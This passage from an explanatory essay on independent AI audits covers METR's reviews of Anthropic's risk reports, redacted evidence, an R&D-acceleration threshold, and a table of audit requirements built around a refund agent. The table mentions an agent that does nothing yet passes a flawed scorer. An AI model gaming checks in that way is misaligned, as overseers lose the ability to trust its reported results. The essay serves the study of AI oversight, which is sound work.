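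METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic's report hadn't established it. A reader who judged the report by its conclusion would have missed the problem, and might have trusted the same kind of survey for a more capable model.

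METR's access has since varied. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the company's internal version of the report to work from, and Anthropic again had a veto. That month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic says it wants to let evaluators see what it can't publish and then share their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

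METR had high access when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, considering it plausible that the models had already crossed it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. If an estimate is uncertain and that close to the threshold, reporting only that it falls below 2 omits most of what a reader needs to know.

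The public can't check METR's reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to release the unredacted report. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

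An auditor with access to more secrets can make a better-informed judgement, but outsiders may be able to check less of it. Assurance levels don't capture this trade-off. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second auditor with the same access could also check whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusion.

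### A table for judging any audit

The questions in this table apply to any audit. The other two columns give the answers for the refund agent.

| Requirement | Question to ask | Evidence that answers it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow for underspecified tasks | Who decided which answers were acceptable, and when? | Acceptable sets fixed before anyone saw the agent's decisions, and a score for each reading of the policy | The key accepts only one decision for a damaged parcel |
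| Give no credit for incorrect solutions | How often does the scorer pass work known to be wrong? | The scorer's error rates on known decisions, and a sample of passes read by hand | An agent that does nothing passes some requests |
| Give no credit for low-confidence guesses | Could the system or the auditor gain by guessing? | A penalty that reflects the cost of a wrong refund, and a probability with every finding | The report gives only accuracy, or lists dozens of suspicions as findings |
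| Hold up when the test changes | What did the auditor vary, and did the conclusion stay the same? | Results for new, repeated and reworded requests, with intervals | The report relies on one score from one run |
| Be checkable by someone else | What can an outsider confirm without trusting the auditor? | The requests with names removed, the decisions, the scoring code, and a signed log that lists exclusions | The managers receive a percentage and a description of the method |
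| Justify the conclusion | Could all the evidence be true and the claim still be false? | A written argument with the strongest objections, the auditor's detection rate on planted faults, and expiry conditions | The report uses February's requests to vouch for the agent at Christmas |
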